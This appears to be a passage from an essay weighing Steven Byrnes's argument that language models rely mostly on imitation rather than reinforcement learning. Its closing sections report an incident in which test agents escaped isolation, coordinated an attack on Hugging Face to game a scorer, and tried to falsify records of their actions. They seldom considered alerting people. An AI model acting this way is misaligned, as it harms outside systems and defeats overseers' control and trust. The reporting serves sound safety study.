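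Engineers could also update the weights after release. One reader mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026 that trains a second network to turn new information directly into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as what he means by continual learning. He leaves open whether some other program could keep updating a language model successfully, but says the learning would then come from that program, not from imitation.

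His argument therefore does not rule out AGI based on language models. Seth Herd, who helped argue for brain-like designs in 2017, thinks language models with memory and other additions may reach AGI first. The reader who defended notes also thought AI companies might automate much of their own research without a machine that could reinvent linear algebra, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. In either case, developers would start with a system that had human habits, and its safety would depend partly on how long those habits lasted.

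Byrnes expects the influence of human text to fade in the sealed box. Some process has to select which new ideas the models keep. If they keep whatever seems right, errors will build up. For example, if 1 per cent of new ideas are wrong and each depends on the one before, a chain of 500 has more than a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Byrnes concludes that the selection has to depend on what achieves results, and that over the centuries this would dilute the influence of human text.

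Byrnes argues convincingly that ideas need some test against results. His inference that this leads to ruthlessness is weaker, because scientists also discard ideas that fail and do not usually become callous as a result. Byrnes would attribute this to their social instincts, but he would need to show that the habits a model learns from human text could not also prevent callousness as its knowledge grew.

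### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning already supplies much of their ability, language models are closer to Byrnes's dangerous category than he thinks. *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, July 2026) compares reinforcement learning's contribution to an elephant and imitation's to Mount Everest.

Part of his argument is that RLVR gives the network much less information than imitation does. Imitation corrects the network at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail test of a long attempt supplies at most one bit. Byrnes calculates from other researchers' estimates that RLVR might contribute only 0.01 per cent of the information from training even if it used half the computing power. Its actual share of computing power is uncertain, and he cites a guess of 20 per cent.

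Several experiments support him. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models that had received RLVR with the same models before it. When a trained model could solve a problem, its earlier version could generally solve it too within roughly a thousand attempts. Karan and Du (2025) made a model without RLVR perform comparably to one with it by sampling its answers differently. In a third experiment, researchers made random changes to a model's weights and took a majority vote among the resulting versions, which also came close to the performance of RLVR.

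Another team, which included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, looked inside the models and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, such as going back to an earlier step or questioning an assumption. *RL in Name Only*, a 2025 conference paper, criticises the theory behind this training. It argues that the usual description of the task treats the model's situation as just the text it has produced so far, which makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs reinforcement learning.

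*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that models trained with reinforcement learning for longer solved some problems on which the original models failed however often they tried. Its graphs go up to 256 attempts. Byrnes considers this conclusion possible but unproven, because a problem may need many correct steps in a row. If a problem needs 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent without adding any new kind of step, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

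This is a good reason to doubt that the trained models discovered something new, but it also shows why the distinction may matter little in practice. Nobody could have got an answer from the original model by asking it again. If the problem were how to break into a company's network, training would have made a harmless system dangerous without adding any new technique.

Byrnes also admits that the experiments used openly available models and are now out of date. One reader thought the experiments described early RLVR well but explained less and less of how RLVR works now. Another suggested that companies now get more out of each problem than the simple calculation implies. For example, they might have a person guide the model to a solution with hints, then train the model on the solution with the hints removed.

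The amount of information may be the wrong measure for judging safety. A reader pointed out that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for requires information but has almost no bearing on safety, whereas a model's goals might take very little information to specify. Byrnes replied that pretraining also shapes goals, but called the reader's overall position on the safety of language models very reasonable. The experiments on problem-solving therefore cannot show that a model's motives come mainly from imitation, even if most of its abilities do.

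Byrnes thinks the two kinds of training lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. He cites Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he believes had no reinforcement learning and which behaved very badly, but in a recognisably human way. Models trained with RLVR more often pursue a score by methods their developers would forbid. Byrnes expects more of this training to dilute the decency that models learned from people, though he does not know how quickly. If a relatively small contribution from reinforcement learning already causes such problems, he regards that as a bad sign for models that receive much more of it.

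### Will language models level off?

Liron Shapira, who interviewed Byrnes for *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, summarises his forecast as language models plateauing before they become truly dangerous. Byrnes's own statement in July 2026 was more cautious. He was confident that language models would never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He only leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity, whether or not they could survive by themselves afterwards. He said the limitation he had in mind was hard to turn into predictions about future models.

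By then, language models had produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. Byrnes argues that mathematicians could understand this result quickly with concepts they already had. He contrasts it with the 200 years of work that took number theory from its beginnings to the Langlands program, a body of ideas that takes a talented student years to understand. Another recent case involved the Jacobian conjecture. As far as Byrnes knew, the model's reasoning had not been published, so mathematicians were still unsure how it had found the answer.

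He accepts that reinforcement learning can create knowledge on that scale, since AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in training runs of at most 72 hours. But he says nobody has got a comparable result by applying RLVR to a language model. A commenter objected that AlphaZero is a poor guide to how quickly progress could happen in other fields, because Go has properties that most of them lack.

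The mathematical results count against any forecast that language models can only repeat what people have already done. They do not refute the narrower claim that these models cannot build up a new system of concepts over a long period. Even if that claim is true, the limit would offer little safety, because a model could do a great deal of damage with existing concepts. Byrnes wants much more work on the dangers of language models, although he considers brain-like AGI more dangerous and more neglected.

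The behaviour of these systems has also given some people hope. The introduction to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the interviewer's surprise at how capable the programming tool Claude Code had become while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. The tool shows that ability and good behaviour can increase together for a time, in ordinary use. A few months later, other agents based on language models behaved very differently.

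### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators did not intend the task to be impossible, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

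OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

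Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so some of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

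| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The same AI model judged that about 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records.

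The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, then carried on. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Among the exceptions, one agent refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email social engineering.

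This resembles the pattern Byrnes expects from reinforcement learning, since the agents went to extraordinary lengths to pass a test by forbidden means. Wijk and colleagues suggest that reward may also explain why the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their thoughts. OpenAI tries to avoid training on those thoughts, so the agents may have learned that their thoughts did not affect the score.

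Other behaviour does not fit a system that cares only about its own score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. They could have learned to do this from human writing about teams and sacrifice, or from later training, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Requests and pressure from other agents may also have contributed.

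The attack is also somewhat relevant to the sealed box, although these agents had internet access and only a few days. They passed detailed notes to successors, shared tools and set up cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. They used new evidence to reject a wrong theory about why their computers kept resetting. But they never corrected their central mistake, which was to believe that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. Any agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag. The notes let the group accumulate useful findings, but they also helped spread this false belief, which directed days of work.

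None of this shows which training process produced the motives. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the model, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An agent's stated reasons show what it was trying to do, but not whether it learned to do so from human text, rewards or both.

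According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, researchers could give the same impossible tasks to versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training. If only the versions with extensive RLVR attacked outside systems, that would support Byrnes, provided the earlier versions were capable of such an attack.
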